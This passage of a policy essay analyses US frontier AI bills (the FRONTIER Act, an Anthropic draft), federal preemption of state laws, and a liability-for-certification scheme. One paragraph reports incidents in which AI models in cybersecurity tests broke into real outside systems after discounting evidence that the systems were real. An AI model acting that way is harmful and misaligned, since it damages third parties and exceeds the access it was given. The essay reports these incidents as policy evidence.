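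The lack of any way to update the rules is the most direct cause of crowding out. Commerce could never set standards for evaluators or define a safe model, and states could not do so instead. In the earlier example, the ceiling would stay at 6 indefinitely. Hashim finds this indefensible from a company whose co-founder, Jack Clark, thinks AI might be able to improve itself without human help within a year.

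Anthropic's head of federal affairs, Anthony Cimino, replied that the preemption wording was "not precise enough" and that the company would revise it. He suggested that later proposals would address some of the other criticisms. His reply leaves open whether the revised text would let officials set standards, which matters more for future rules than the exact list of state laws.

Anthropic also had reasons to want a judge involved. The government had forced it to withdraw two models in June, and the Pentagon had designated it a supply chain risk in a separate dispute. A president with broad power to suspend models could misuse it against a company he disliked. But the FRONTIER Act already offers hearings and court review after an emergency order. Anthropic's draft would have a court act first, which protects companies better but delays the response to a dangerous model.

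The leaked draft is much better evidence of what a company wants than lobbying disclosures are, but it doesn't show that Congress would have accepted the text. Critics could immediately point out what the draft omitted because the FRONTIER Act was already available for comparison, and Anthropic promised changes within days.

### The case for one national rule

Companies and legislators often argue that one federal rule would prevent a patchwork of conflicting state laws. *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act*, from Rep. Obernolte's office, gives this as a purpose of the bill. The patchwork is modest for now because the three state laws are so similar, but the problem would grow if more states passed laws with incompatible requirements.

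Bullock makes a stronger case based on what state governments can do. The Illinois act gives no agency explicit power to write detailed rules for auditors, so companies may be able to choose the most lenient auditors. California cannot make a company publish a better framework than the law's vague wording requires. Bullock calls xAI's framework cursory and general but says it complies. Under the June draft, Commerce could set a minimum quality for these frameworks and take away an auditor's licence.

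He adds that any serious intervention in frontier AI will almost certainly have to come from the federal government, which has far more staff and expertise than a state. But it can't build the capacity to intervene in a few weeks after a disaster. A modest federal law passed now would train the officials who might later run a licensing system. The law could therefore crowd in stronger regulation, even if its first version worked badly.

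But Commerce could write regulations, license auditors and train staff just as well if states were free to set stricter rules. Only the argument about uniformity supports overriding stricter state laws. The bills include preemption because Republicans such as Obernolte wanted it, so a federal standard that let states go further might have no chance of passing. If so, the realistic choice is between a federal standard that overrides stricter state laws and no federal standard.

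Bullock accepts that trade in principle, but not on the terms of the June draft. He would support replacing state laws on audits, transparency and incident reporting with stronger federal versions. He judged the draft harmful overall because its preemption was much broader than that, and because it would block state laws from 2027 to 2029 that might be politically impossible in 2026. The FRONTIER Act addresses much of his first objection by listing the subjects it preempts, but it strengthens the second by dropping the three-year limit.

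States have also supplied many of the ideas in the federal bills. Bullock says the June draft copies some of California's transparency provisions almost word for word, and IAPP's *A view from DC* calls the draft's audits a dramatic expansion of the Illinois requirement. A permanent ceiling would stop states from trying further ideas on the subjects it covers, so Congress would have to look elsewhere for improvements.

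### Whether a crisis reopens stricter options

The events of 2026 are an early test of whether a shock makes legislators consider stricter rules or just pass the bill already in front of them. The first shock was Anthropic's announcement of Mythos in April, and the White House responded with its voluntary testing order of 2 June. Two days later the first House draft proposed compulsory audits, and seven weeks after that the FRONTIER Act added the power to suspend a model. Federal proposals therefore became stricter quickly after the first shock, though none of these texts included a licensing requirement.

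A second shock came within days of the bill's introduction. Between 30 July and 9 September, Anthropic disclosed four incidents in which its models had broken into real outside systems during cybersecurity tests. In *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (September 2026), the company said it had told the models they were in a simulation, but a configuration error had connected them to the internet. The models discounted evidence that the systems were real. CNN and The Indian Express reported similar break-ins by models from Meta and Google.

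Hashim argues that these incidents, along with warnings from AI company employees, changed the politics and warranted stronger federal bills. The next prominent proposal, from Anthropic, was weaker. It kept the general structure of the FRONTIER Act, with outside evaluators and preemption of the same three subjects. It also kept that bill's thresholds for casualties and damage, which Stanciuc traces to California's AI laws. A definition written for a light disclosure law thus became part of the test for blocking a model.

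Those thresholds make the bills a poor fit for the break-ins, which caused nowhere near $1 billion in damage. Under the FRONTIER Act, the Commerce Secretary could have suspended the models only by finding that they posed an imminent risk of far greater harm. The bill's reporting rules fit better because they would require developers to report a loss of control over a model within 72 hours. But a company might argue that a test with a faulty internet connection was a configuration error, not a loss of control.

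This is limited evidence that an existing draft anchors the debate after a crisis, because a company wrote the October text to suit its own interests and Congress had little time to produce a new bill between the disclosures and the midterms. Other proposals before Congress also still included stricter ideas.

An existing draft can also help keep standards high. Critics attacked Anthropic's text mainly for being weaker than the FRONTIER Act. Without that bill, they would have had to compare the text with state disclosure laws, and a federal power to block models might have looked ambitious. But some critics may have ended up defending the FRONTIER Act as the strict option even though they would have preferred a licensing requirement.

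States could react to a crisis without waiting for Congress, and Hashim believed in October that stronger state laws were imminent. If he was right, a federal ceiling passed soon after the incidents would do the most damage, because it would block states when they were most willing to act. The June draft's three-year limit would reduce that damage only if public concern lasted that long.

### Certification in return for protection from lawsuits

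A standard can also stop courts from holding developers to a stricter rule. *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (Ball, 2025) proposes that governments authorise private bodies to certify frontier developers. A developer that chose to join and met a heightened standard of care would be protected from tort claims (lawsuits for damages) over customers' misuse of its models, while one that stayed out would remain liable as before. California's SB 813 follows a similar idea.

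Ball doubts that a single government regulator could keep up with AI. Several private bodies could try different methods at once, and the government could withdraw authorisation from any that did badly. The bodies would oversee whole companies, including their internal models and research practices, because a rule based on one model's size soon goes out of date. They could also pass safety information between competitors that might break antitrust law by sharing it directly.

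The incentive can produce safety measures that the threat of lawsuits would not. Suppose there is a 1 per cent chance each year that someone misuses Tern's model and causes $2 billion in harm, and that victims would win half the resulting lawsuits. The expected harm is $20 million, of which Tern would expect to pay $10 million. Better safeguards would cut the chance to 0.6 per cent but cost $6 million. Under ordinary liability they would save Tern only $4 million, so it would not buy them. If they also earned Tern full protection from lawsuits, they would save it $10 million, so it would buy them.

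Expected harm then falls from $20 million to $12 million. But victims used to recover half their losses and now recover nothing, so their expected uncompensated loss rises from $10 million to $12 million. A scheme can therefore reduce harm and still leave victims worse off, unless it includes a compensation fund or compulsory insurance.

Competition between certifiers could undermine even the gain in safety. If a second certifier required measures costing only $1 million that cut the chance of misuse to 0.95 per cent, Tern would prefer it, and expected harm would be $19 million. Ball's proposal includes safeguards against a race to the bottom, but they depend on the government being able to recognise a lenient certifier. A government that lacks the expertise to regulate developers may also struggle to judge their certifiers.

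The scheme would also turn a private standard into a limit on what courts can demand. A jury can now find a company careless even if it followed normal industry practice. Certification would prevent that for misuse claims. It would also lead to fewer lawsuits, which often reveal internal documents. A legislature could repeal the protection later, but by then every certified company would have a reason to defend it.

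Protection from lawsuits would be a weak incentive to guard against the worst risks, because no company could pay for a catastrophe. Ball's proposal also covers only misuse by customers. If Tern's model broke into a hospital's computers on its own, as models broke into other companies' systems in the summer of 2026, the hospital could presumably still sue.

The two House texts give legal protection to auditors instead of developers. Under the FRONTIER Act, people harmed in a catastrophe could sue a licensed auditor only for death or serious injury caused by wilful misconduct, which they would have to prove by clear and convincing evidence. Without such protection, few firms might agree to assess a model that could cause billions of dollars in damage. But with it, a careless auditor would have little to fear except losing its licence, so deterring carelessness would depend largely on whether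 Commerce was willing to revoke licences.
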